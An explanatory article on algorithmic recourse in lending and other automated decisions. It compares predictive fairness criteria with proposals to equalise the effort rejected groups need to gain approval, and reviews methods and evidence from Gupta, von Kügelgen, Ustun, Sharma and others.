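# Fair recourse: should fairness rules cover what rejected people must do to be accepted?

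## Rejection, recourse and fairness in prediction

Algorithmic recourse is the set of changes a person could make to get a favourable decision from an automated system that has rejected them, such as one that decides on loans, job interviews, insurance or public services. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) brought the idea into machine learning in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, arguing that people who cannot change such a decision have lost their say over something that affects their livelihood. Fair recourse is a proposal, under development since 2019, that a system should not require rejected members of one group to do far more than those of another to be accepted. It grew out of earlier work on algorithmic fairness, which compares how often a system accepts people from different groups and how often it makes mistakes about them.

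### How a lender's rule sorts applicants

Consider a lender that approves or refuses credit. It holds a list of facts about each applicant, which researchers call features and write as x. A classifier is a rule h that turns x into one of two decisions, approval (h(x) = +1) or refusal (h(x) = −1). Lenders usually learn such rules from the records of past borrowers. Here is an invented one with three features, counting money in thousands of dollars:

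score = income − 2 × debt − 3 × past defaults

The lender approves anyone who scores 24 or more. An applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $8,000 and two past defaults scores 40 − 16 − 6 = 18 and is rejected. The profiles that score exactly 24 make up the decision boundary, the surface that separates accepted from rejected people. This rule is a linear classifier, meaning it only adds and subtracts weighted features, so its boundary is a flat plane. A neural network's boundary can have almost any shape. The applicant with 18 points is some distance from the boundary, on the rejected side.

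The lender wants to approve people who will repay. It can fail by approving an applicant who defaults, which is a false positive, or by refusing one who would have repaid, which is a false negative. An approved applicant who repays is a true positive, and a refused applicant who would have defaulted is a true negative. Lenders seldom observe directly whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so researchers often look at how refused applicants handled their other debts.

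Now suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups. The groups differ in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. In group 0, 60 of the 100 would repay. In group 1, 30 would. The lender's decisions come out like this:

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
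|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 48 | 12 | 4 | 36 |
| Group 1 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 63 |

Whether this lender treats the two groups fairly depends on which numbers in the table ought to match.

### Four criteria of predictive fairness

Predictive fairness covers any criterion that constrains the decisions or their errors. Here A is the group, Y is the true outcome (1 for someone who would repay, 0 for someone who would default), and Ŷ is the lender's decision (1 for an approval). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the share of group 0 that the lender approves.

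Demographic parity means equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The lender in the table approves 52 of the 100 applicants in group 0 and 31 of the 100 in group 1, so it violates demographic parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this criterion. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing 40 people from group 0 carefully and 40 from group 1 at random, though only about 12 of those from group 1 would repay. Second, a lender with perfect foresight would violate it by approving exactly the 60 people in group 0 and the 30 in group 1 who would repay.

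Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalised odds instead. Under equalised odds the approval rate may differ between groups overall, but not among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender in the table passes because, in each group, it approves 80% of the people who would repay (48 of 60 and 24 of 30) and 10% of those who would default (4 of 40 and 7 of 70).

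Equal opportunity keeps only the half of that condition that concerns qualified people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

If the lender approved 14 of the would-be defaulters in group 1 instead of 7, it would break equalised odds but still satisfy equal opportunity, because the 80% rates would not change. "Equal opportunity" here is a property of a classifier, not substantive equality of opportunity, the philosophical view that circumstances people did not choose should not hold them back.

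Calibration applies to a score and not to a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the lender converts its points into a number R between 0 and 1, which it reads as the probability of repayment. The score is calibrated within groups if, for every value r and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

Of every 100 people with a score of 0.8, that is, 80 should repay in group 0 and 80 in group 1.

These criteria conflict when groups repay at different rates. The lender in the table satisfies equalised odds, but 92% of the people it approves in group 0 repay (48 of 52), compared with 77% in group 1 (24 of 31). Approval is therefore weaker evidence of creditworthiness in group 1. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the general result that if approved people repay at the same rate in both groups but the groups' overall repayment rates differ, the classifier must have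 unequal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay. Let v be the average score of repayers and u the average score of defaulters, and require both to be the same in each group. Group 0, with 60 repayers and 40 defaulters, gives 60v + 40u = 60, or u = 1.5(1 − v). Group 1, with 30 repayers and 70 defaulters, gives 30v + 70u = 30, or u ≈ 0.43(1 − v). Both equations hold only if u = 0 and v = 1, which means that the lender predicts perfectly. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that calibration is compatible with equalising a single type of error, such as the false negative rate, but that even this does no better than randomising some of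 an existing classifier's predictions.

The choice of fairness rule also affects lenders' profits. Hardt and his co-authors used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under each rule. A lender would keep 99.3% with a single cut-off for all races, but black applicants who would not default would find it much harder to qualify than white ones. It would keep 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The ordering is more useful than the percentages, because the data are old and "default" meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a new loan.

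Popoola and Sheppard (2026) still give the same formulas for the first three definitions in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications. Other criteria include counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group.

### The nearest approved profile

None of the four criteria is much help to the applicant on 18 points, who wants to know how to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a kind of explanation that gives people something to work with and leaves the inside of the classifier closed. A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest profile to the applicant's own that the classifier would accept: "had your debts been $5,000, you would have received the loan". As a problem in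 mathematics:

minimise d(x, x′) over all profiles x′ with h(x′) = +1

Here x is the applicant's profile, x′ is a candidate profile, and d is a distance between them. Wachter and her co-authors solved a softened version of the problem, minimizing the distance plus a weighted penalty for missing the desired score. They raised the weight until the score came close enough. The method works with any classifier trained by small successive adjustments, including neural networks.

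Which approved profile is nearest depends on d. Suppose the lender adds up the changes, counting one unit for each thousand dollars and one for each past default. The applicant needs six more points, which could come from $6,000 more income (a distance of 6), $3,000 less debt (a distance of 3) or two fewer past defaults (a distance of 2). The nearest approved profile is therefore one with no past defaults. This accurately explains the refusal, but it is useless as advice because nobody can undo a default.

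Wachter and her co-authors recommended a more careful distance, which divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a person's value and the median). If those gaps were $10,000 for income, $4,000 for debt and one for defaults, the three distances would become 0.6, 0.75 and 2, and the explanation would point to income. Income is something the applicant may be able to change, but only by luck, because the formula does not separate what a person can change from what they cannot.

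In an experiment with law students' data, researchers trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average prediction. Even with the distance measure they recommended, the changes for the two black students included both a higher exam score and being white. The researchers rightly took this as useful evidence that the predictions depended on race. They also conceded that a single counterfactual may require changing facts the person cannot alter, and suggested offering several different ones.

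### From explanation to recourse

Ustun and his co-authors put the restriction into the problem itself. Their starting point is the action, a list of changes a to the applicant's features:

minimise cost(a; x) over all actions a in A(x) with h(x + a) = +1

A(x) is the set of actions feasible for a person with profile x. An immutable feature, such as age in their examples, cannot change. A conditionally immutable feature can change in only one direction; for example, people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Other limits rule out impossible changes, such as going from five credit cards to half a card. If past defaults cannot change and the cost is the number of units changed, the applicant's lowest-cost action is to pay off $3,000 of debt.

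The cost function assigns a number to the effort each action takes, and the cost of recourse is the lowest cost of any action that leads to approval. Ustun and colleagues required only that doing nothing have zero cost and that larger changes never have a lower cost than smaller ones. Many functions meet these conditions, and they suggested measuring changes in percentiles of the population, so that dollars and credit cards share a scale. One of their functions records the largest percentile shift that an action involves. A cost of recourse of 0.25 then means that every route to approval requires moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Another function assigns a higher cost to the same shift near the top, so that raising income from the 90th to the 95th percentile costs more than raising it from the 50th to the 55th. By default, both functions assume for convenience, rather than from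 evidence about people's lives, that a percentile is equally hard to gain in every feature.

Sometimes no feasible action works. An applicant with ten past defaults starts 30 points down, and would need an income of $54,000 even with no debts. If the feasible set caps this person's income at $50,000, they have no recourse, so the result depends on the cap. Ustun and his co-authors preferred loose limits, which would count this person as having recourse but show an auditor how difficult it is. They also wrote the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number choices, which standard software can solve to find the easiest action or prove that none exists. The method of Wachter and her co-authors cannot prove that no action exists, because it may recommend changing race even when a feasible change is available.

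Repeating the search for different combinations of features produces a flipset, a list of actions that would each turn the refusal into an approval. In one invented example, the applicant could cut their credit cards from five to three, reduce their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. A person who follows one item but also changes a feature not on the list may be refused again.

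Ustun and his co-authors tried the method on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained a series of classifiers, changing only a setting that makes the model use fewer features. Accuracy barely changed, but the median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39 percentile shifts, and some people lost recourse altogether. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to notice. The cause was a feature marking whether a person had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would let people recover with time.

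Both optimisation problems assume that changing one feature leaves all the others unchanged. Researchers who drop this assumption use structural causal models, which are sets of equations describing how features affect one another.

### What each approach holds fixed

*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) contrasts predictive fairness and recourse by what each treats as fixed. Work on predictive fairness takes the data, and so the people in it, as unalterable and adjusts the classifier until the chosen rates match, whereas work on recourse takes the classifier as given and treats the rejected person as someone who can act. *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two by time. Fairness measures apply at the moment of decision, and recourse concerns what can happen afterwards.

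Predictive fairness criteria and recourse also require different information. An auditor can check demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity knowing only each person's group, outcome and decision. Calibration requires the score instead of the decision. To compute recourse, the auditor needs the features, the classifier, a view about what people can change, and a cost for each change. If the applicant with 18 points belongs to group 0, that person counts under the predictive criteria as one of the group's 48 refusals, and an applicant with 23 points would count the same way. In a recourse calculation they differ, because the first must pay off $3,000 of debt to be accepted and the second $500.

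## Why fair predictions do not guarantee fair recourse

The argument for fair recourse is about what happens when differences in the cost of recourse fall along group lines. It has five premises:

1. A refusal is often not final. People pay off debts, earn more or retake a test and then apply again, and the lender's rule determines how much they have to change.
2. That effort is a cost to them, and being able to overturn a refusal is valuable.
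3. Predictive fairness criteria do not limit how far below the line the rejected people fall.
4. A lender can therefore satisfy these criteria and still demand much more of one group's rejected members than of another's.
5. People do not choose their sex, race or age, so a system that demands more of one group needs a justification for doing so.

If all five premises hold, fairness criteria should cover the changes a system requires as well as its decisions. A single example is enough to prove that predictive criteria allow unequal recourse. The premises about value and justification are moral, and most of the disagreement is about them.

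### Two groups with the same approval rate

In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, a credit card company looks at one feature, income, measured from the average, so that X = 0 is an average income. Incomes in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with N(0, 1) for group 1 and N(0, 4) for group 0. The second number is the variance, so the standard deviation is 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 0. The company approves everyone above zero and refuses everyone below it. Its decisions are always correct because the example assumes that everyone above zero deserves a card and nobody below does.

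This company passes the predictive tests. A bell curve centred on zero has half its area on each side of zero, so the company approves 50% of each group and satisfies demographic parity. In both groups, it approves all the deserving applicants and none of the undeserving ones, so it also satisfies equalised odds and equal opportunity. If it gives a score of 1 to those it approves and 0 to the rest, the scores are calibrated too.

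The cost of recourse here is the rise in income that a rejected person needs, which is simply the distance from X up to zero. Call this shortfall s. Averaging it over the rejected half of a group with standard deviation σ gives

average shortfall = ∫₀^∞ s × [2 / (σ√(2π))] × e^(−s² / 2σ²) ds = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

Rejected people therefore need, on average, about 0.80 more units of income in group 1 and 1.60 more in group 0. If one unit is $10,000, that is about $8,000 in group 1 and $16,000 in group 0. A $10,000 raise would get a card for 68% of rejected people in group 1 but only 38% in group 0.

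Group 0's incomes are more spread out but not lower on average, so its approved members are also above the line by twice as much. Better prediction would not help, because the company already predicts perfectly. The example satisfies even counterfactual fairness, and the company could not easily fix the problem by changing the rule.

Unequal spread is only one way to produce the gap. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) presents three pairs of score distributions that satisfy demographic parity but leave one group's rejected members much further from the cut-off. In one pair, the two groups' high scorers are alike, but the disadvantaged group's low scorers are much further behind. This is closer to what people usually mean by disadvantage than the income example is.

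Equal recourse does not guarantee fair predictions either, as von Kügelgen and colleagues point out. The lender in the earlier table refuses 48 of 100 applicants in one group and 69 of 100 in the other. If each of those 117 people had to pay off $3,000 of debt to be approved, recourse would be equal, but the lender would still violate demographic parity.

### Gaps in lending data

The income example proves that the gap is possible, but it has only one feature and a company that never makes a mistake, so it doesn't show whether real lending data contain such gaps.

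Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, compared the effort that rejected women and men needed to reach approval. They used 9,195 American mortgages from 2018, matching borrowers' sex from federal disclosure data with repayment records. Women and men repaid at almost identical rates (93.1% and 93.2%) and had similar credit scores. Women reported lower incomes but also took out smaller loans, so a gap in either direction was possible. The researchers trained classifiers to satisfy standard criteria for fair predictions, and found that the women these classifiers rejected still needed more effort to reach approval than the rejected men. They call this masked inequality. The study's main weakness is that everyone in the data had received a mortgage. The rejected applicants are borrowers whom the model would have turned down, and they may differ from people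 whom real lenders turned down.

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested whether standard repairs for unfair predictions also make recourse fairer. They used five datasets, four on credit and one on incomes, with three kinds of model and three methods of finding a similar profile that the model would approve. One repair, reweighting, gives some people more weight during training. On a set of home equity loans, it brought the ratio between two groups' true positive rates from 1.33 to 1. But across all the experiments, the average recourse gap rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale where 1 means changing every feature by its full range. Another repair, resampling people close to the decision boundary, improved predictive fairness and narrowed some of the recourse gaps.

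These gaps are small, and the researchers' way of measuring exaggerates them. They set the gap to zero whenever the disadvantaged group had the easier route, so random variation alone would produce a positive average. In the smallest dataset, one group had only 14 rejected people. The results are good evidence that making predictions fair does not reliably make recourse fair, but much weaker evidence that it makes recourse less fair.

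### Why the route to approval matters

This matters only if recourse is worth having. Gupta and colleagues argue that it is, whether or not the decisions are fair, because people should be able to do something about their circumstances. A system that decides based on things people cannot change takes that ability away. Ustun and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. If some defendants would get the same prediction even with their criminal record cleared, the model in effect condemns them for their age.

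Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, give the fullest defence. (Venkatasubramanian also worked on the paper by Gupta and colleagues, so the two arguments are not independent.) They borrow from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls a good modally robust if it delivers a benefit across many possible situations, not only the present one. Friendship is an example, because a friend would still be on your side if things went badly. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is also such a good, because someone who has it can get a harmful decision reversed now and can count on being able to do so in future.

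That assurance makes long-term planning possible. In Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's example, a person needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal damages the whole plan. They cite research from New Jersey on people whose driving licences the state had suspended, often for reasons unrelated to road safety. It found that 42% lost their jobs, and 45% of those who did could not find another. For readers who prefer Kantian ethics, they offer a parallel argument from dignity, which they take to rest on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) presents a second account alongside theirs, in which recourse matters because it gives people real options.

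These arguments establish that everyone should have some recourse, but not that it should be equally difficult for everyone. Gupta and colleagues argue for the second claim by describing what they call "token recourse". A lender that only has to offer recourse could tell one group's rejected business owners to take an inexpensive course in money management and tell another's to double their net worth. Both groups would nominally have recourse, but the lender would still be discriminating. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that rich and well-connected people already have plenty of recourse, since they can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket or call in a favour to get a job. On this view, fair recourse would improve the distribution of something that already exists.

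Von Kügelgen and his co-authors treat recourse as a fairness criterion in its own right. Earlier researchers had mostly seen differences in recourse as a sign of biased predictions. That interpretation doesn't apply to the credit card company, whose predictions are unbiased. The objection to the company must be that people in one group have to work harder than "similar" people in another to achieve the same goal, which violates the idea of a level playing field.

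Deciding who counts as "similar" is difficult. The person a quarter of the way up their own group's income ranking is $6,700 short of approval in group 1 and $13,500 short in group 0. These two people have different incomes and are similar only in their position within their own group. Explaining why that position should count requires a theory of fairness.

### Effort and circumstance

The economist John Roemer's theory belongs to luck egalitarianism, a strict form of substantive equality of opportunity that allows unchosen circumstances no influence. Roemer adds that circumstances also affect how much effort people make, so he groups people with the same circumstances into types and compares each person's effort only with that of others of the same type.

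*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) illustrates this with job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Suppose that the median woman in some country has 10 years of schooling and the median man has 13. A woman with 12 years might then rank at the 80th percentile of women, while a man with 13 is at the 50th percentile of men. Roemer would say that she has made more effort, although he has more schooling. Opportunity is equal when people at the same rank within their types have the same prospects:

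F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π) for every rank π and any two circumstances c and c′

Here u is the benefit a person receives and F is its distribution.

Bell and colleagues apply this to recourse with an example of two invented students, Anne and Dawn, who apply to a school's gifted programme. An algorithm rejects both and tells them how much to improve their maths scores. Anne starts just below the cut-off, and Dawn starts far below it, probably because of her family's socioeconomic position. Both work hard and improve a great deal. Anne gets in on her next attempt, but Dawn still has not got in after reapplying three times. Bell and colleagues regard this as unfair because Dawn's starting point reflects her type rather than anything particular to her. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that such gaps come from unequal chances to build up qualifications, not from innate ability.

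It is less clear whether the credit card company meets Roemer's condition. The company approves the top half of each group, so people at the same rank within their groups get the same decision. If the decision is the only benefit that counts, the company meets the condition. It fails only if the remaining shortfall also counts as part of how people fare, and only if that shortfall is measured in dollars. Two rejected people at the same rank are short by different dollar amounts, but each would have to climb the same number of places within their own group. Roemer's theory can therefore support fair recourse, but only for someone who already accepts that the shortfall counts and should be measured in dollars.

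Recourse also measures a different kind of effort from the one Roemer discusses. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues point out that the cost of recourse is hypothetical, because it is the effort someone would still have to make, whereas many ideas of fairness concern the effort they have already made. Two applicants with identical CVs may have the same cost of recourse, though one of them worked far harder to get there. In a pre-registered experiment, the researchers found that people judging fairness gave more weight to how a feature had changed over time than to its total. Dawn's story involves both kinds of effort, since she has already made a lot of progress and still has a lot to do. Roemer's theory supports giving her credit for past work more directly than it supports reducing the work that remains.

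The theory is also hard to apply in practice. Because it compares people only with others of their type, a school with one place left is unsure how to rank Anne against Dawn. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) calls this an apples and oranges problem.

### Risk, the bar and the claim to equality

A lender could reply that some groups are further from approval because they are further from being able to repay. Fang and colleagues accept this and say that a gap in required effort is not in itself evidence of unfair treatment. They treat it as a reason to check whether the lender could shrink the gap without weakening its assessment of risk. Bell and colleagues also allow that a gap may be appropriate in some settings.

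Whether differences in risk justify unequal recourse depends on which features put one group further from acceptance. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) describes an insurer whose model treats owning a minivan as a sign of low risk. A customer could buy a minivan and get a better prediction without becoming any less likely to make a claim. If recourse is harder for one group because fewer of its members own minivans, the insurer cannot defend the gap by appealing to risk, because closing it would leave the risk unchanged. Errors in the data can also put people further from acceptance. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention people whose records show defaults that never happened, and who need a correction rather than a plan for self-improvement.

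Income is different because it affects whether people can repay. In that case the reply justifies the refusals, but it does not settle who should pay to close the gap. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that public subsidies may sometimes be better than a new rule for the lender.

Gupta and colleagues expect critics to say that equalising recourse "lowers the bar for the disadvantaged". They answer that this assumes somebody set the bar correctly, when its position may itself be evidence of disadvantage. This is a fair answer for a real lender whose cut-off rests on old and partial records, but not for the credit card company, whose bar is correct by construction. A recourse gap also does not show whether a bar is in the wrong place. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that research on recourse usually begins once the target is fixed, so the evidence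 has to come from elsewhere, such as how rejected applicants handled their other debts. In the case of the two business owners, however, the critics are wrong about which group had the lower bar. One group could already get its loans by taking a cheap course, so the bar was lower for that group from the start.

The rule a lender will apply to the next application determines how hard it is for a rejected person to get approved, even if the lender gives no guidance. This is a reason to reject the view, held by some people, that fairness rules don't apply to recourse at all. They might argue that what a rejected person does next is that person's business and that any guidance from the lender is only advice, but the person will face the lender's rule with or without that advice.

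Advice raises its own problems. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only route is risky surgery. Recommending the surgery would imply that those who decline it have only themselves to blame. The two propose a limit on burden. If even the least burdensome route exceeded the limit, the system would still describe it but warn that it is probably too onerous to pursue.

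If recourse matters because it lets people plan their lives, each person needs a route to acceptance they can manage. It is not obvious why it should also matter that someone else's route is easier. A rule that requires only equality could even have a perverse result, because the credit card company could meet it by making approval harder for group 1 until its rejected members were also $16,000 short on average, and nobody would be better off. The worry about token recourse does not justify requiring equality, because a limit on how difficult recourse can be would also rule out token routes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's arguments, which emphasise the least well off, fit a guarantee of manageable recourse better than a guarantee of equal recourse.

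Comparison between groups matters more when places are limited. If Anne's gifted programme has 30 places, the students with the shortest routes will fill them first, so Dawn's chances depend both on whether she can manage her route and on how it compares with theirs. Comparison is also a useful check. Both groups might be under the limit while one regularly needs twice as much effort as the other, and a lender that never compared them would have no reason to ask which feature was responsible. But when credit is plentiful, both groups need little effort, and the features reflect real risk, then there is little to object to, and a limit on effort is the more natural rule.

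## Equalising the average distance to approval

Gupta and colleagues proposed the first formal criterion of recourse fairness in 2019. For each rejected person, they take the distance to the nearest profile that the classifier would accept. They average these distances within each group and require the averages to be close:

|r(G₁⁻) − r(G₀⁻)| ≤ ε

Here G₁⁻ and G₀⁻ are the rejected members of groups 1 and 0, r is the average distance to approval in each set, and ε is a tolerance that the developer sets. The developer looks for the most accurate classifier that meets the condition. In the credit card example, the averages are about $16,000 and $8,000, so the company fails the condition for any tolerance below $8,000. With more than two groups, von Kügelgen and colleagues use the largest gap between any pair.

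The criterion leaves out the feasible sets that Ustun et al. used to rule out impossible changes, because it is meant to compare groups, not to advise individuals.

The shortest route to approval depends on the decision boundary, so equalising its average length across groups means moving the boundary. Gupta and colleagues reject the alternative of keeping the classifier and recommending actions that take equal effort on average in both groups. Some people would then be advised to do more than necessary, and they could ignore the advice and take the easier route.

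### Adding the gap to training

The main method uses a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the people to accept from the people to reject by the widest possible margin. If the boundary is flat, each profile x has a score w·x + b, where w lists the features' weights and b is a constant, and the classifier accepts positive scores. The distance from a profile to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

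where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the lender's rule from the first section, the weights are 1, −2 and −3, so ‖w‖ is √14, or about 3.7. The applicant with 18 points is six points short and therefore 6 / 3.7 ≈ 1.6 units from the boundary. The shortest line to it raises income by about $430, cuts debt by about $860 and, impossibly, removes 1.3 past defaults.

To allow for features that are harder to change, the method multiplies each feature by a cost and computes |w·Cx + b| / ‖w‖, where C holds the costs. This formula is wrong because it rescales the person's profile without rescaling the boundary. Suppose past defaults have a cost of 2 and the other features a cost of 1. An applicant with an income of $46,000, debts of $8,000 and two defaults scores 24 and is already on the boundary, but the formula puts that person 1.6 units away. Dividing |w·x + b| by ‖C⁻¹w‖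 gives the correct distance, zero. The experiments set every cost to 1, so the mistake did not affect them, but they also never tested the cost weights.

For curved boundaries, the method uses a kernel, a function that in effect adds combinations of the original features, such as squares and products. A flat boundary in this larger feature space is curved in the original one. The method also measures distances in the larger space, so they no longer correspond to amounts of money or effort.

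Training then solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + ν Σ ξᵢ + λE

subject to −E ≤ u ≤ E, and yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ with ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every person i

The first term widens the margin. The second penalises each person who ends up on the wrong side of the boundary or inside the margin, where yᵢ is +1 for people the classifier should accept and −1 for the rest. These two terms make up an ordinary support vector machine. The added term is λE, where E limits the size of u, the gap between the groups' averages, and λ sets how heavily a larger limit is penalised. The developer therefore chooses how strongly to penalise unequal recourse instead of setting a fixed tolerance for it.

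There is a circularity here. The gap depends on whom the classifier rejects, which nobody knows until training is over. The method gets round this by repetition:

1. Train an ordinary support vector machine and record whom it rejects.
2. Treat that list as fixed, and train again with the penalty on the gap.
3. Record whom the new classifier rejects, and go back to step 2.

The procedure stops when the list no longer changes. Gupta and colleagues do not prove that this ever happens, and it might not, since each move of the boundary can change who is on the wrong side of it. Their experiments ran for ten rounds.

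Fixing the list makes each round fairly easy. With a flat boundary, the average score of a set of people is the score of their average profile, so recourse is equal when the average rejected profiles of the two groups have the same score. The researchers show that the penalty is equivalent to taking an otherwise standard problem and adding one artificial data point, built from the difference between these two profiles.

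However, their formula for the gap divides by the size of the whole group, although their definition averages over only the rejected members. In the earlier example of equal recourse, the lender refuses 48 of 100 applicants in one group and 69 of 100 in the other, and each rejected applicant must pay off $3,000. The formula gives averages of $1,440 and $2,070, so the model would be trained to close a $630 gap that does not exist.

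### Models without a formula for distance

Many classifiers, such as those that combine hundreds of decision trees, have no simple formula for the distance to the boundary. For these, Gupta and colleagues use LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one. For each person, LIME generates artificial profiles, records the model's decision on each, and fits a linear classifier that gives more weight to profiles closer to the person's own. The researchers fit this classifier on the ten most important features and take the person's distance to its flat boundary as an estimate of the distance to the real boundary.

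They then give each person a weight and train the model again. Accepted people keep a weight of 1. A rejected person's weight is the smallest distance among rejected people divided by that person's own distance, so someone four times as far away as the nearest person has a weight of a quarter. Mistakes about rejected people far from the boundary matter less in training, and the boundary tends to move towards them.

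The formula for the weights does not use group membership. The method therefore narrows the gap only to the extent that one group has more distant members than the other, and it treats distant members of both groups the same way.

### How far the gaps shrank

The researchers tested both methods on German credit records, credit card customers, another credit dataset called Give Me Credit, and records of American defendants used to predict whether they will reoffend. They sampled 1,000 people from each dataset for each method, except that they used 5,000 credit card customers for the support vector machines. They held back a fifth of each sample for testing. The table shows how much the average gap shrank, first among the people used for training and then among those held back.

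| Dataset | Groups compared | Linear SVM | Polynomial SVM | Random forest | Logistic regression | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Women and men | 80% / 0% | 91% / 23% | 64% / 42% | 8% / 53% | 37% / 60% |
| Credit cards | Married and other | 52% / 29% | 51% / 50% | 41% / 99% | 90% / 100% | 83% / 95% |
| Reoffending | Women and men | 84% / 16% | 99% / 23% | 59% / 43% | 29% / 52% | 49% / 56% |
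| Give Me Credit | Under 35 and older | 90% / 9% | 100% / 55% | 83% / 70% | 20% / 100% | 66% / 14% |

The support vector machines (SVMs) closed most of the gap for the people in their training data, but much less of it for new people. With a flat boundary, the gap shrank by an average of 77% for the first group and 14% for the second. A lender would care about the second figure, because its future applicants are not in the training data. On the German data, the average gap for new people did not shrink, although it shrank in more than half of the runs.

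In the last three columns, which use the reweighting method, the gap shrank more for new people than for the people in training in eight of the twelve cases. With logistic regression on Give Me Credit, for example, it fell by 20% in training and by 100% in testing. Nothing in the method would make it work better on new people, so much of this difference is probably chance. Every test set had only 200 people, and each average covers only the rejected members of one group.

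Accuracy fell by no more than 1% with the support vector machines. With reweighting it mostly fell by 2% or less, but it fell by around 7% on the reoffending data and Give Me Credit. The support vector machine method did worse in later simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, where it cut accuracy from 86–90% to 66–68% whenever the boundary had to be flat.

### Burden as an audit

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, proposed almost the same average as a way of auditing a finished classifier. They call it burden:

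burden(g) = average of d(x, c*) over the rejected members of group g

Here c* is the closest accepted profile that their search can find. The search is a genetic algorithm, which starts with random profiles that the classifier accepts and keeps those closest to the rejected person. It then alters some of their features at random, swaps features between profiles, discards any profiles that the classifier no longer accepts, and repeats. The auditor needs only the classifier's decisions, and can hold features such as race constant or limit the range of others.

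Sharma and colleagues applied this to a neural network that uses American census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Black people and people in the "Other" racial category had a higher burden than the remaining groups. The researchers also ran the search twice for individuals, once with race fixed and once with race free to change. For one person, the distance fell from about 1.6 to 1.15 when race could change, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race.

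Burden depends on the search as well as the classifier. If a search finds poor routes for one group, that group will seem further from acceptance than it is. Cavus and Yardimci compared three searches and found that the choice made a significant difference to the gaps in distance. One search, which picks the most similar accepted person in the training data, left larger gaps, while an evolutionary search left gaps close to zero on all five datasets. They conclude that the search matters more than the type of model. Their evidence that model type matters less is weaker, because the difference between model types narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058) with only five datasets.

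If a lender passes a search tool's suggestions on to applicants, a gap created by the tool affects everyone who follows them. If applicants work out for themselves what to change, only the decision boundary matters, and an auditor should use whichever search finds the nearest approved profiles.

Burden can also be used to check methods that change the classifier. In *FaiR-N*, Sharma and Paydarfar (2020) trained neural networks with a penalty for unequal recourse, using the difference between each network's two output scores as a quick substitute for distance. They then measured burden separately with the genetic algorithm. On the census data, the difference in burden between men and women fell from 0.68 to 0.06, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

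### Closing the gap without helping anyone

Two groups can have the same average distance to approval even if some of their members are much further from it than others. Suppose that two rejected members of one group are each $5,000 short of approval, and that two rejected members of another are $500 and $9,500 short. The averages are equal, but the last person has by far the hardest task. As future work, Gupta and colleagues suggest equalising the whole distribution of distances, a standard that these two groups would not meet.

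The average can also improve when a lender treats a group worse. Suppose 69 rejected members of a group are $6,000 short of approval on average, and a new classifier leaves them where they are but also rejects 11 people who are each $500 short. The group's average falls to about $5,200, although nobody has gained and 11 people have lost their loans. Dividing by the size of the whole group, as the printed training formula does, would avoid rewarding this. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier trained by the 2019 method looked balanced until they accounted for how many people it rejected in each group.

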